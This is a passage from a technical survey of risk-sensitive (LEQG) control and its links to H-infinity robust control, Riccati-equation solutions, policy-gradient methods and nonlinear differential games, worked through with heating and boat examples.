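The founding papers make three statements about separation and certainty equivalence that seem to contradict each other but are all correct, because they refer to different ways of dividing the controller into parts. Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson wrote that the separation theorem holds but certainty equivalence does not. Whittle wrote that modified versions of both hold. Bensoussan and van Schuppen wrote that the separation property does not hold in general.

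| Solution | What the estimator depends on | What the gain depends on |
|---|---|---|
| LQG | model and noise | model and cost |
| Speyer and colleagues, general case | model and noise, for the whole history | model, cost and estimation errors |
| Whittle | model, noise and past state cost | model, future cost and process noise |
| Bensoussan and van Schuppen | model, noise and past state cost | model, cost, process noise and sensor noise |

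Bensoussan (2009) explains in *Optimal control of linear stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index* that separation, in the ordinary sense, means the controller applies a deterministic feedback rule to the Kalman filter's estimate. An engineer could then design the filter without knowing the cost, and the feedback rule without knowing the noise. Neither is possible for the LEQG problem, because V depends on Q and Γ depends on V.

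Speyer and colleagues estimated the entire state history, which made their estimator independent of the cost function. The estimator can therefore be computed separately from the control gain. Certainty equivalence still fails, because the gain depends on the covariance of the estimation errors.

Whittle divided the problem at the present moment into a past stress, which depends on past costs and readings, and a future stress, which depends on future costs and process noise. A designer can compute Π without knowing anything about the sensors, and V without knowing any future cost. The two are combined only in the factor (I − θVΠ)⁻¹. Bensoussan and van Schuppen included this factor in their gain Γ, which is why their gain depends on the sensors. Whittle applied the factor to the estimate instead, so the remaining gain is Jacobson's.

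Whittle's principle is weaker than the original one. Van de Water and Willems's definition gives an order of −x̂/2 in the last hour of the heating problem, or −0.75 degrees for an estimate of 1.5. With θ = 0.1 and V = 0.5, the optimal LEQG order is −0.85, so the property fails under their definition. Whittle still solved the known-state problem first and then inserted an estimate, but his estimate depends on the cost. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, later described a similar two-step procedure, in which only the forecasting step changes, for decision makers who distrust their model.

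The filter contains the cost only because the criterion counts past costs that the controller could not observe. Vitale's criterion, which also includes discounting, leaves them out. In Vitale's solution, x̂ and V come from the ordinary Kalman filter, but the factor (I − θVΠ)⁻¹ remains. The appropriate version depends on the decision maker. A company that must pay the whole heating bill at the end of the month has a reason to count the hidden part, while someone who treats past losses as irrelevant to future decisions does not.

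All these solutions also assume one controller with access to every reading. Fan, Speyer and Jaensch considered other information patterns, including decentralised ones, in *Centralized and decentralized solutions of the linear-exponential-Gaussian problem* (1994).

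## Glover and Doyle, 1988: the link with H-infinity control

Jacobson's game shows that a risk-averse controller acts as if an opponent were choosing the noise. Around 1980, control engineers began to design for worst-case disturbances because LQG controllers could become unstable when the real plant differed slightly from its model. They developed H-infinity control, a theory without probabilities or attitudes to risk. Yet in 1988 Keith Glover and John Doyle showed that one of its controllers is the long-run LEQG controller.

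### An LQG controller with almost no margin

A stability margin measures how far a plant can depart from its model before the controlled system becomes unstable. With exact measurements of the state, the continuous-time LQG regulator has a good margin. The system remains stable as long as the actuator delivers more than half the commanded effort, with no upper limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose whole abstract reads "There are none," showed that no margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

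Doyle's proof is an unstable plant with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w,  y = x₁ + v.

The same noise w, of intensity s, enters both equations, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost rate is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The number m is the strength of the actuator, which the controller assumes to be 1. The feedback gains equal f and the filter gains equal d, where

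f = 2 + √(4 + q),  d = 2 + √(4 + s),

and the closed loop can be stable only if m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = s = 1, the plant becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6 per cent stronger than in the model, and with q = s = 10,000, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough. Since f and d are always above 4, no choice of q and s keeps the plant stable if the excess is more than 6.25 per cent. Raising either the weight on the state or the assumed noise makes the design in this example more fragile, though Doyle noted that engineers often did so in the hope of making a design less sensitive. The expected cost does not reflect this fragility, because it is calculated with m exactly 1.

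### Zames and the worst frequency

In a feedback loop with plant P and controller C, the sensitivity function 1/(1 + PC) is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. George Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, treated reducing sensitivity as an optimisation problem separate from stabilisation, and showed that uncertainty about the plant limits how far feedback can reduce it. Kwakernaak (1993), in the tutorial *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, dates H∞ optimisation to a 1979 conference paper in which Zames minimised the peak of the sensitivity function over all frequencies.

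The peak is the H-infinity norm. For a stable system G, it equals both the largest amplification of a sine wave at any frequency and the largest ratio of the output's root energy to the input's, over all inputs with finite energy. With several inputs and outputs, the amplification at frequency ω is the largest singular value of the matrix G(ω). The "H" refers to the mathematician Hardy, who studied the space of functions to which G belongs.

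In the heating problem with gain L, the weather w is the input and z = (x, u) is the output, so the squared length of z is the hourly cost. The temperature error follows x_{t+1} = (1 − L)x_t + w_t, and the squared amplification is

|G(ω)|² = (1 + L²)/(1 + (1 − L)² − 2(1 − L)cos ω).

With the LQG gain of 0.618, amplification peaks at ω = 0, which corresponds to a constant disturbance. A draught that cools the room by 1 degree an hour leaves it 1.62 degrees too cold, while the heater adds 1 degree an hour. The hourly cost is 1.62² + 1² = 3.62, so the norm is √3.62 = 1.90. A disturbance that changes sign every hour has a squared amplification of 0.72.

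The LQG cost is the average of |G(ω)|² over all frequencies, because white noise contains all frequencies in equal amounts. In H-infinity control, the cost depends only on the frequency where |G(ω)| is largest.

### What a norm bound protects against

Suppose the difference between the plant and the model is a stable system Δ, which takes z as its input and feeds an extra disturbance back into the plant. If the closed loop amplifies signals by at most γ, and Δ amplifies them by less than 1/γ, then a signal that passes through both comes back smaller, so it dies out and the plant remains stable. Kwakernaak explains that the bound in this small-gain argument is also necessary if the designer wants to allow for every Δ of a given size.

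For the heating problem, let the real room follow

x_{t+1} = (1 + δ)x_t + (1 + ε)u_t + w_t.

The model error returns δx + εu, so it amplifies z by at most √(δ² + ε²). The LQG loop has a norm of 1.90, so the loop is stable whenever this factor is below 1/1.90 = 0.526. The limit is exact here, as the case δ = 0.447 and ε = −0.276 shows. Temperature errors then grow by 44.7 per cent an hour on their own, the heater delivers 27.6 per cent less than ordered, and the LQG controller only just fails to reduce the error.

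When the designer knows more about the possible errors, the same bound can be far too strict. If only the heater is wrong, the LQG loop is stable for every ε between −1 and 2.24, but the small-gain argument guarantees stability only between −0.526 and 0.526. Kwakernaak calls this conservativeness a serious handicap. It is worst when a single parameter varies, because a bound large enough to cover that variation also allows for many errors that cannot occur.

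The guarantee also depends on where disturbances enter the model. In Doyle's plant, a wrong actuator strength adds (m − 1)u to the second equation only, whereas w enters both equations equally. No value of w can reproduce that error, so a norm bound from w and v to the cost gives no direct guarantee against it. A designer who distrusts the actuator has to include a disturbance there. If that disturbance has standard deviation r per unit of noise, a norm below γ guarantees stability for |m − 1| < r/γ. Doyle similarly suggested in 1978 adding fictitious noise when designing the filter.

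### The risk-sensitive cost at each frequency

The link with risk sensitivity comes from calculating the long-run LEQG cost frequency by frequency. Take a stable closed loop G, driven by white noise of unit variance, with a single output z_t and total cost Σz_t². Over T steps, the outputs form a Gaussian vector. If λ_1, …, λ_T are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, a rotation of the coordinates turns the cost into

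C = Σλ_i ξ_i²,

where the ξ_i are independent standard normal variables. The risk-sensitive cost of a single squared normal variable is −(1/θ) log(1 − θ). With the factor λ_i it becomes −(1/θ) log(1 − θλ_i), and the costs of independent terms add up. The cost per step is therefore

−(1/(θT)) Σ log(1 − θλ_i), if every θλ_i < 1.

For large T, the eigenvalues are distributed like the values of |G(ω)|² at T equally spaced frequencies. This is Szegő's theorem on the covariance matrices of stationary processes. The sum becomes an integral over frequency, and with several outputs the long-run cost per step is

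J = −(1/(2πθ)) ∫ log det(I − θG*G) dω,

with ω running from −π to π and G* standing for the conjugate transpose of G. Won, in *Cost Distribution Shaping*, cites Glover and Doyle for this formula.

For positive θ, J is finite if θ|G(ω)|² stays below 1 at every frequency, that is, if the norm of G is below 1/√θ. If the norm is larger, some eigenvalue exceeds 1/θ once the task is long enough, and the cost is infinite. Keeping the exponential criterion finite thus requires a bound on worst-case amplification, although its breakdown at first looked like a defect of Gaussian tails. A negative θ turns the determinant into det(I + |θ|G*G), which is finite for every stable system, so risk-seeking control implies no such bound.

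As θ tends to 0, −(1/θ) log(1 − θ|G|²) tends to |G|², and J tends to the LQG cost. The average of the next term in the expansion, (θ/2)|G|⁴, equals (θ/4) times the variance of the cost per step, so the variance is twice the average of |G|⁴. For the LQG heating controller, the average of |G|⁴ is 3.51, which gives the variance of 7.02 per hour found earlier.

A positive θ gives extra weight to the frequencies at which the controller performs worst. For the LQG heating controller at θ = 0.25, the steady draught contributes 9.39 to the LEQG integrand, compared with 3.62 in the LQG cost. The disturbance that alternates every hour contributes 0.80, compared with 0.72. The optimal LEQG gain of 0.758 reduces the squared amplification of the steady draught from 3.62 to 2.74 and raises that of the alternating disturbance from 0.72 to 1.02.

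### The theorem and its sign

Among controllers that keep the norm below γ, H-infinity theory needs some further criterion to select one. A common choice is the entropy integral, which Mustafa and Bernstein (1990), in *LQG Cost Bounds in Discrete-Time H2/H∞ Control*, define as

−(γ²/2π) ∫ log det(I − γ⁻²G*G) dω.

This is J with θ = 1/γ². For a stabilising linear controller, J is finite at that θ if the controller's norm is below γ and infinite if its norm is above γ. Minimising the entropy under the norm bound is therefore the same problem as minimising the long-run LEQG cost. Glover and Doyle proved that the H-infinity controller with extremal entropy is the stationary LEQG controller.

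Glover and Doyle published the result twice in 1988. In *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound*, they described every controller that meets the bound and pointed out the relation to Whittle's problem, using Whittle's sign for θ. In *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, a conference chapter, they presented the equality as a direct relation between robust and stochastic control.

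The chapter describes the LEQG controller as maximising the entropy, whereas most later work describes it as minimising the entropy. The controller is the same, and only the sign in front of the integral differs. With the minus sign above, entropy equals J and the controller minimises it. The terminology changed around 1989. Denis Mustafa and Glover wrote about maximising an entropy integral in 1988, but their 1990 book is titled *Minimum Entropy H∞ Control*. *Entropy-minimising and risk-sensitive control rules* (Whittle, 1989) and *Solutions to the H-infinity general distance problem which minimize an entropy integral* (1990) also use the minimum.

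The entropy integral is an entropy difference for an auxiliary filter. According to Won, a stable filter F changes the information entropy of a signal, per sample, by the average of log|det F| over frequency. If F satisfies F*F = I − θG*G, the change is −θJ/2. The integral does not measure how uncertain the controlled state is, and it is not the relative entropy used in later work on model error.

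Whittle developed the link further in his 1990 book *Risk-sensitive Optimal Control*. Glover and Doyle had assumed without proof that the best long-run LEQG controller is linear and does not change with time. In *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) gave what they believed to be the first rigorous proof of this, for the case where the state is measured exactly.

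The equality between entropy and LEQG cost also depends on the system's structure. Peters and Iglesias (1999) showed in *The relationship between minimum entropy control and risk-sensitive control for time-varying systems* that the two can differ when the system varies over time. They coincide for time-varying systems that have a state-space representation, meaning that a finite set of state variables summarises the past.

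### The heating problem at its limit

For a constant gain L between 0 and 1, the squared norm of the heating loop is 1 + 1/L², the reciprocal of the limit on θ found earlier. For gains between 1 and 2, the squared norm is (1 + L²)/(2 − L)², and the worst disturbance alternates in sign. The lowest norm for a constant gain is √2, at L = 1.

The link shows that no linear controller, however complicated, can have a norm below √2. Such a controller would have a finite long-run risk-sensitive cost at θ = 0.5, but Jacobson's recursion gives an infinite long-run cost there, even for the best controller.

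| θ | Required norm 1/√θ | LEQG gain | Actual norm | Mean cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no bound | 0.618 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.667 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.758 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.58 | 0.884 | 1.51 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

At moderate θ, the controller stays well within the bound. This margin disappears as θ approaches the breakdown point, where the LEQG controller becomes the H-infinity optimal one. At L = 1 the squared amplification is 2 at every frequency, so there is no peak left to reduce. Moving from the LQG gain to L = 1 raises the tolerated model error √(δ² + ε²) from 0.526 to 0.707 and the mean cost by 24 per cent.

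A designer can use this correspondence to choose θ based on how much model error the controller must tolerate, rather than how much variance is worth a unit of mean cost. If it must tolerate an error of 0.5, a norm below 2 is enough, and θ = 0.25 guarantees such a norm. But in this example, the LQG controller already tolerates 0.526, so this requirement gives no reason to use a positive θ.

### Two Riccati equations

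Before 1988, H-infinity controllers were difficult to compute. The standard method of 1984 solved several Riccati equations of increasing size and often produced controllers with many more state variables than the plant. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the problem to two Riccati equations and a controller with as many state variables as the plant. They first derived the formulas by the old method. The controller appeared to have three times as many states as the plant, but two thirds of them cancelled after some tedious algebra. Because the answer was so simple, they looked for a more direct proof.

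Their system is in continuous time, with disturbances in both the plant and the measurements. In the notation of the LEQG problem, the two equations are

A'X + XA + Q − X(BR⁻¹B' − γ⁻²W)X = 0,

AY + YA' + W − Y(H'N⁻¹H − γ⁻²Q)Y = 0.

A controller with a norm below γ exists exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The first equation has a stabilising solution X that is positive semidefinite.
2. The second has such a solution Y.
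3. The spectral radius of XY is below γ².

With θ = 1/γ², the first equation is the stationary form of Jacobson's equation for Π, the second is the stationary form of Bensoussan and van Schuppen's equation for V, and the third condition is Whittle's coupling condition. These conditions keep an expectation finite in the LEQG problem, and in the H-infinity problem they determine whether any controller can meet a deterministic bound.

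When they hold, one suitable controller is

dx̄/dt = Ax̄ + Bu + γ⁻²WXx̄ + ZYH'N⁻¹(y − Hx̄),

u = −R⁻¹B'Xx̄,  Z = (I − γ⁻²YX)⁻¹.

Doyle and his co-authors call it the central controller. It resembles a Kalman filter followed by a feedback gain, but the filter includes a term for the worst disturbance, γ⁻²WXx̄, and Z increases the correction from each measurement. As γ tends to infinity, both changes vanish, leaving the LQG controller.

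Near the end of their paper, Glover and Doyle derive the same controller by Whittle's method, maximising the sum of past and future stress. In this derivation, x̄ = Zx̂ is Whittle's shifted estimate of the state.

As an example, take the earlier continuous-time plant, dx/dt = u + w and y = x + v, with all weights and noise intensities equal to 1. Its breakdown point of θ = 0.5 becomes the condition γ² > 2. At γ = 2, the central controller is

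dx̄/dt = −2.60x̄ + 1.73y,  u = −1.155x̄.

For the same plant at θ = 0.25, Bensoussan and van Schuppen's formulas give a gain of 1.73 and a filter gain of 1.155. The two gains have swapped values because x̄ is 1.5 times x̂. Any given sequence of measurements still produces the same control.

| Controller | Norm | Mean cost per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| LQG | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Central, γ = 2 | 1.84 | 2.38 |

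The central controller has a 19 per cent higher average cost and reduces the worst amplification by 24 per cent. Any γ above 1 would be attainable with exact measurements of the state, so the noisy sensor raises the best attenuation level from 1 to √2.

The formulas do not give the smallest possible γ directly, so a designer picks a value, checks the three conditions, then lowers or raises γ and tries again. Doyle and his co-authors point out that even calculating the H-infinity norm of a given system requires such a search, while the LQG cost comes from one linear matrix equation.

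### The controllers that the link leaves out

The equality applies to only one controller in the set that H-infinity theory describes. Doyle and his co-authors prove that every controller achieving a norm below γ consists of the central controller connected in a fixed way to a stable system Φ, whose norm is also below γ. Setting Φ to zero gives the central controller. Any other allowed Φ gives a controller that satisfies the same worst-case bound but does not minimize entropy.

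The LEQG controller does not necessarily have the lowest mean cost among controllers that meet a norm bound. In the heating problem with γ = 2, all constant gains between 0.577 and 1.214 meet the bound. They include the LQG gain of 0.618, which has the lowest mean cost of any controller, but the entropy criterion selects 0.758. At γ = 1.58, the LQG gain no longer meets the bound. A gain just above 0.816 does, with a mean cost of about 1.72, compared with 1.81 for the LEQG gain.

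Mustafa and Bernstein would have preferred to minimise the LQG cost under the norm bound, but to their knowledge nobody had solved that problem by 1990. They minimised upper bounds on the LQG cost instead. For unit noise W = I, three such bounds are

tr P ≤ −γ² log det(I − γ⁻²P) ≤ tr[P(I − γ⁻²P)⁻¹],

where P solves the Riccati equation for the chosen gain. The middle one is the entropy. At γ = 2 and the LEQG heating gain, they are 1.76, 2.32 and 3.14, and the true mean cost is 1.67. With exact measurements of the state, Mustafa and Bernstein proved that the same gain minimises all three. The LEQG gain therefore doesn't depend on choosing the entropy in particular, although all three bounds are stricter than the mean itself. Whether this extends to noisy measurements was one of their open questions.

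The justification for the entropy criterion depends on the designer's aim. A designer who accepts the exponential cost has a reason to minimise J, and the resulting controller also satisfies the norm bound. If the designer wants only the norm bound, the only reasons to minimise J are that the central controller is easy to compute and that it approaches the familiar LQG controller as γ becomes large.

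### Searching for the gain directly

Reinforcement learning often adjusts a controller step by step to lower its cost. For the ordinary LQG problem with exact measurements, this is safe if the steps are small enough. The cost tends to infinity as the gain approaches the boundary of instability, so small steps that keep lowering the cost cannot cross it. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed that this barrier can be missing when the controller must also satisfy a norm bound.

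In the heating problem with θ = 0.25, the lowest permitted gain is 0.577. As L falls towards this limit, J rises from its minimum of 2.32 to only 3.44, then jumps to infinity beyond it. At the upper limit, 1.214, J reaches 6.17. The finite costs at permitted gains therefore do not show an algorithm that its next step will break the bound. With several state variables, the set of permitted gains may not be convex, so the average of two acceptable controllers can be unacceptable.

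Zhang, Hu and Başar studied three methods. For a given gain L, each begins by solving for its cost matrix Π and the noise-adjusted matrix Π̃ from Jacobson's recursion. Let

E = (R + B'Π̃B)L − B'Π̃A,

which is zero at the optimum. With step size η, the updates are:

- Policy gradient: L − 2ηEΔ_L, where Δ_L is a matrix that sums the effect of noise over time.
- Natural policy gradient: L − 2ηE.
- Gauss–Newton: L − 2η(R + B'Π̃B)⁻¹E.

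When the heating problem starts at L = 0.6 with θ = 0.25, Π = 2, Π̃ = 4 and E = −1. Δ_L is large near the boundary, here 5.56, so a policy-gradient step with η = 0.1 gives a gain of 1.71, far outside the permitted range. A natural policy-gradient step with the same η gives 0.8. The Gauss–Newton method with η = ½ also moves to 0.8, then to 0.760 and 0.758, while J falls from 2.77 to 2.33 and 2.32. With η = ½, the Gauss–Newton method is the same evaluation and improvement procedure that Howard and Matheson used for finite systems.

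Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that the last two methods, with suitable step sizes, keep every intermediate gain within the norm bound without a separate correction. They call this implicit regularisation. Both methods converge to the best gain even though the problem is not convex. The error falls at least sublinearly from the start, and faster near the optimum under certain conditions. A plain gradient method has no comparable guarantee. Staying within the bound matters when learning on a real machine, where an unsafe intermediate controller may do damage before the algorithm can correct it.

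### Systems that switch between regimes

*Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint* (Xiang and Shi, 2026) studies linear systems whose coefficients change abruptly with the state of a Markov chain, such as a stock market that alternates between bull and bear phases. The controller knows the current regime and one of the two sources of noise, while the disturbance may depend on both sources.

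As in Jacobson's game, the controller minimises a quadratic cost and the disturbance maximises it, with a penalty of γ² per unit of the disturbance's energy. Because the players have unequal information, Xiang and Shi split the state into the part that the controller can estimate and the remaining error, to which only the disturbance can respond. They complete the square separately in each part, which yields linear feedback rules for both players. They also derive a threshold γ*, the counterpart of √2 in the heating problem, and prove that their controller meets the required attenuation level. In the investment example, they vary γ to see how the investor's strategy and the worst disturbance change.

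In Xiang and Shi's model, the control and the disturbance also affect the size of the random noise. The state is then generally not Gaussian, even with fixed linear feedback, so the log-determinant formula for J no longer applies. Xiang and Shi work with the game alone and do not use an exponential cost.

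## From 1990: differential games for nonlinear systems

Jacobson, Whittle, and Glover and Doyle all worked with linear systems, where Gaussian integrals and frequency responses give exact formulas. Neither tool carries over to nonlinear systems, but the formulation of control as a game against a disturbance does. From about 1990, control theorists used this formulation to extend both H-infinity and risk-sensitive control to nonlinear systems.

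### The disturbance as a player

Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard built H-infinity control on this game in their 1991 book *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*. A controller achieves the attenuation level γ if, for a system that starts at rest,

∫(x'Qx + u'Ru)dt ≤ γ²∫|w|²dt

for every disturbance w. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives the payoff of a differential game, in which the controller minimises and the disturbance maximises. The bound holds if the maximising player cannot make the payoff positive. With γ² = 1/θ this is Jacobson's game, and nothing in the definition requires the system to be linear.

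As an example, take a plant that drives itself away from zero, dx/dt = x³ + u + w, with running cost x² + u². Suppose there is a function V that is zero at x = 0, is never negative, and satisfies

V'(x)(x³ + u + w) + x² + u² − w²/θ ≤ 0

for every w. Integrating over time then gives the required bound. The worst disturbance is w = θV'/2 and the best control is u = −V'/2. Inserting both and setting the left-hand side to zero leaves a quadratic equation for V', so that for positive x

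u = −[x³ + √(x⁶ + (1 − θ)x²)]/(1 − θ).

At θ = 0.25, which corresponds to γ = 2, this control is close to −1.155x near zero, which is the control for the linearised plant, but at x = 1 it is −3.10. The linear controller is too weak for larger deviations. At x = 1.2 it applies −1.39 against a drift of 1.73, so the state diverges.

With several state variables, V' becomes a gradient and the quadratic equation becomes a partial differential equation, which rarely has an explicit solution.

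### Whittle's maximum principle

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard tool of deterministic control, avoids that equation by giving conditions along a single optimal path. Whittle generalised it to the exponential criterion. For the noisy system

dx = b(x, u)dt + √ε dβ,

where β is Brownian motion and L(x, u) is the running cost, let

H = L(x, u) + λ·b(x, u) + (θ/4)|λ|².

The vector λ, the costate, measures how fast the remaining cost changes with the state. Along the path that Whittle's principle selects, u minimises H and

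dx/dt = b(x, u) + (θ/2)λ,  dλ/dt = −∂H/∂x.

Only the terms with θ are new. They make the predicted path drift toward higher cost, as the opponent does in Jacobson's game.

In a simple example, a boat drifts towards a rock and has one minute to steer into a channel on either side. Its sideways position is x, the channels are at −1 and 1, and the cost is ∫u²dt + (|x_T| − 1)². The boat moves according to dx = u dt + √ε dβ. If it starts at x = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, the principle gives λ = −1.2 and a steady control of 0.6 to the right. The opponent pushes back with 0.3, so the predicted final position is 0.4. Another solution steers left at 0.73. Both paths satisfy the conditions, so one has to compare their costs, which are 0.54 on the right and 0.81 on the left, net of the opponent's penalty.

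Whittle's principle is exact for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Otherwise it is a large-deviation approximation. Large-deviation theory describes how fast the probabilities of unusual events fall as the noise shrinks. A path that follows dx/dt = b + w instead of dx/dt = b has a probability of roughly exp(−∫|w|²dt/(2ε)). If the risk parameter grows as θ/ε while the noise shrinks, the exponential weight exp(θC/(2ε)) grows at a comparable rate, and the product is

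exp((θ/(2ε))[C − ∫|w|²dt/θ]).

For small ε, the path with the largest value in the square brackets dominates the average. An unlikely path matters only if its extra cost exceeds its penalty. This is how the opponent's quadratic penalty arises from Brownian noise.

The derivation, which Whittle described as heuristic, also covered noisy measurements and produced an approximate updating rule for nonlinear filters. James, Baras and Elliott (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, called these results not rigorous but very insightful.

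### The logarithmic transform

For a controller that knows the state, a short calculation connects the noisy problem to the game without any approximation. Let the risk parameter be θ/ε and let V(t, x) be the lowest risk-sensitive cost from time t onwards. Then φ = exp(θV/(2ε)) is the lowest expected exponential cost. Dynamic programming gives

∂φ/∂t + min over u of [b·∇φ + (θ/(2ε))Lφ] + (ε/2)Δφ = 0,

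where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. The derivatives of φ are

∇φ = (θ/(2ε))φ∇V,

Δφ = (θ/(2ε))φΔV + (θ/(2ε))²φ|∇V|².

Inserting them and dividing by (θ/(2ε))φ yields

∂V/∂t + min over u of [b·∇V + L] + (ε/2)ΔV + (θ/4)|∇V|² = 0.

Without the last term this is the Bellman equation for the expected cost. For positive θ, the last term is itself the result of a maximisation:

(θ/4)|∇V|² = max over w of [w·∇V − |w|²/θ],

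with the maximum at w = (θ/2)∇V. The equation therefore describes a game in which an opponent adds w to the drift b and pays |w|²/θ for it. In the linear problem V = x'Πx plus a constant, so the opponent's drift is θΠx, as in Jacobson's game.

While ε is positive, Brownian noise still moves the state, so the game is stochastic. The players control the drift, and the payoff is an expected value. As ε tends to 0, the term (ε/2)ΔV and the noise disappear, leaving a deterministic game. Taking this limit separates two effects of randomness. The noise spreads the state in all directions, and risk aversion makes the controller act as if there were also a systematic push in the worst direction.

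The boat has the same noise channel as control channel, and here a further substitution, exp(−(1 − θ)V/(2ε)), turns the equation into the heat equation. The exact optimal control then follows from a Gaussian integral. These are the values at x = 0.1 for θ = 0.5, with one minute left:

| ε | Spread of the noise over the minute | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
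| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0 (limit) | 0 | 0.60 |

Whittle's approximation gives 0.60 in every row. With substantial noise, the boat may still end up on the other side of the rock, so it is better to wait before committing to a channel. The approximation does not capture this because it includes only the dominant path. At x = 0.8, one channel is clearly better, and the approximation is already accurate at ε = 0.1, giving 0.133 compared with the exact 0.132.

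### Proving the small-noise limit

James and colleagues list several studies from the early 1990s that obtained the deterministic game as a small-noise limit for nonlinear systems. In 1992, Matthew James treated finite-horizon problems with exact measurements. He showed that the risk-sensitive problem is equivalent to a stochastic differential game, then let the noise and the risk parameter tend to zero. To first order, the controller is the ordinary deterministic control plus a correction for noise, which comes from the term (ε/2)ΔV in the equation for V, and a correction for the opponent, which comes from (θ/4)|∇V|².

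Also in 1992, Wendell Fleming and William McEneaney applied the logarithmic transform to stochastic differential equations and proved that V converges to the value of the game. Fleming later stated the finite-horizon theorem in *Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control and Differential Games* (2006). The controls must come from a closed and bounded set, and the drift must have bounded first derivatives. The noise coefficient, the running cost and their first derivatives must be bounded, as must the final cost and its derivatives. V then converges uniformly on every bounded part of the state space as the noise vanishes.

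If costs are bounded, the expectation of exp(θC/(2ε)) is always finite, so breakdown cannot occur. But this assumption excludes the linear-quadratic problem, which the theory was meant to generalise, because quadratic costs are unbounded. For that problem, the same limit follows from Jacobson's explicit solution below the breakdown point.

The proof needs a suitable notion of solution, because the limiting value function may have kinks. For the boat it is

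V(t, x) = (|x| − 1)²/(1 + (1 − θ)(T − t)),

which has a peak at x = 0, where the best direction switches from left to right. The derivative does not exist there, so the equation makes no sense at that point. It is not enough to require the equation wherever V is smooth. Suppose the boat had no final cost. Staying still would then cost nothing, so the correct V is zero. But the function

min{0, |x| − (1 − θ)(T − t)/4}

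also satisfies the equation away from its kinks and is zero at the final time. It is negative near x = 0, which is impossible for a cost ∫u²dt in a game whose opponent can choose w = 0.

Viscosity solutions exclude such functions. At a kink, one replaces V in the equation with any smooth function that touches it there. The left-hand side must then be at least zero if the smooth function touches from above, and at most zero if it touches from below. The boat's upward peak meets these conditions. The false solution fails at its downward point, x = 0, where a horizontal function touches it from below and the left-hand side equals (1 − θ)/4, which is positive. Under the assumptions above, there is exactly one bounded, Lipschitz continuous viscosity solution, so the limit of V must be that function.

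### Who moves first

The result of a differential game can depend on which player sees the other's choice. It is called the upper value when the disturbance reacts to the present control, and the lower value when the control reacts to the present disturbance. Fleming emphasised that the small-noise limit is the upper value.

To see why, suppose the controller can choose only the sign s = ±1 of the noise, so that dx = s√ε dβ. Brownian noise is symmetric and its next movement is unknown, so the choice of sign makes no difference. In the upper game, the opponent sees s and pushes in the harmful direction, which contributes (θ/4)|∇V|² to the equation. In the lower game, the controller sees the push and reverses it, so the opponent should do nothing and the contribution is zero. Only the upper game matches the noisy problem. If the noise coefficient does not depend on the control, as with the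 boat, the two games have the same value.

Fleming also gave the limit a probabilistic reading, in which maxima take the place of sums and sums take the place of products. The ordinary expectation of C then becomes

max over w of [C(w) − ∫|w|²dt/θ],

where the negative penalty serves as the likelihood of w. In this max-plus calculus, the most likely disturbance has likelihood zero and all others have negative ones. *Max-plus Stochastic Control and Risk-sensitivity* (2009) proves by viscosity methods that the risk-sensitive value converges to the max-plus value as risk aversion grows. A remaining difficulty is to describe what the controller may know. Fleming had a class of strategies that gives the upper value, but its definition refers to every possible strategy of the opponent, and Fleming left it open whether a more intuitive one exists.

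### Noise with memory

Many real disturbances, such as river flows, network traffic and the forces in viscoelastic materials, have memory, which Brownian noise lacks. Criens and Nendel (2026) extended the small-noise limit to these cases in *A Small-Noise Analysis of Controlled Functional Differential Equations with Gaussian Noise*. The drift may depend on the whole past path, and the noise may be any of a broad class of Gaussian processes. The drift must be Lipschitz continuous in the path, and the cost must be bounded and uniformly continuous.

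They prove that all limits of the risk-sensitive cost lie between the lower and upper values of a deterministic game. If those values are equal, the cost converges to their common value. One sufficient condition is that the game's payoff is convex in the control and concave in the disturbance, in a generalised sense. The proof does not need stochastic integration, because the noise is added to the state and each noise path determines the state path directly.

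The opponent's penalty depends on the memory of the noise. For fractional Brownian motion, a Gaussian process with a memory parameter H between 0 and 1, the variance after time T is T^(2H), and the smallest penalty for displacing the noise by d at time T is d²/(θT^(2H)). For a displacement of 1 at T = 0.25, this penalty is 4/θ for ordinary Brownian motion (H = 0.5) and 9.2/θ for persistent noise with H = 0.8. Persistent noise of this kind rarely moves far over short times, so a risk-averse controller can make less allowance for it.

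### Information states for nonlinear systems

All these results assume that the controller knows the state or can at least see the noise path. James, Baras and Elliott solved the problem with noisy measurements in discrete time, for

x_{k+1} = b(x_k, u_k) + w_k,  y_{k+1} = h(x_k) + v_k,

where both noises are Gaussian with variance ε. They assumed a finite horizon M, controls from a closed and bounded set, and bounded, uniformly continuous functions b and h. The running cost L and final cost Φ are also bounded, uniformly continuous and never negative. They noted that these assumptions are stronger than necessary, and that b, for example, may grow linearly.

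In the linear problem, the mean x̂ and the covariance summarise the past. Here the summary is a whole function of the state, q_k(x), which weights each possible present state by its probability and by the exponential of the costs that led to it. After a new measurement it becomes

q_{k+1}(z) = ∫ρ(z − b(x, u_k)) ρ(y_{k+1} − h(x)) exp(θL(x, u_k)/(2ε)) q_k(x)dx,

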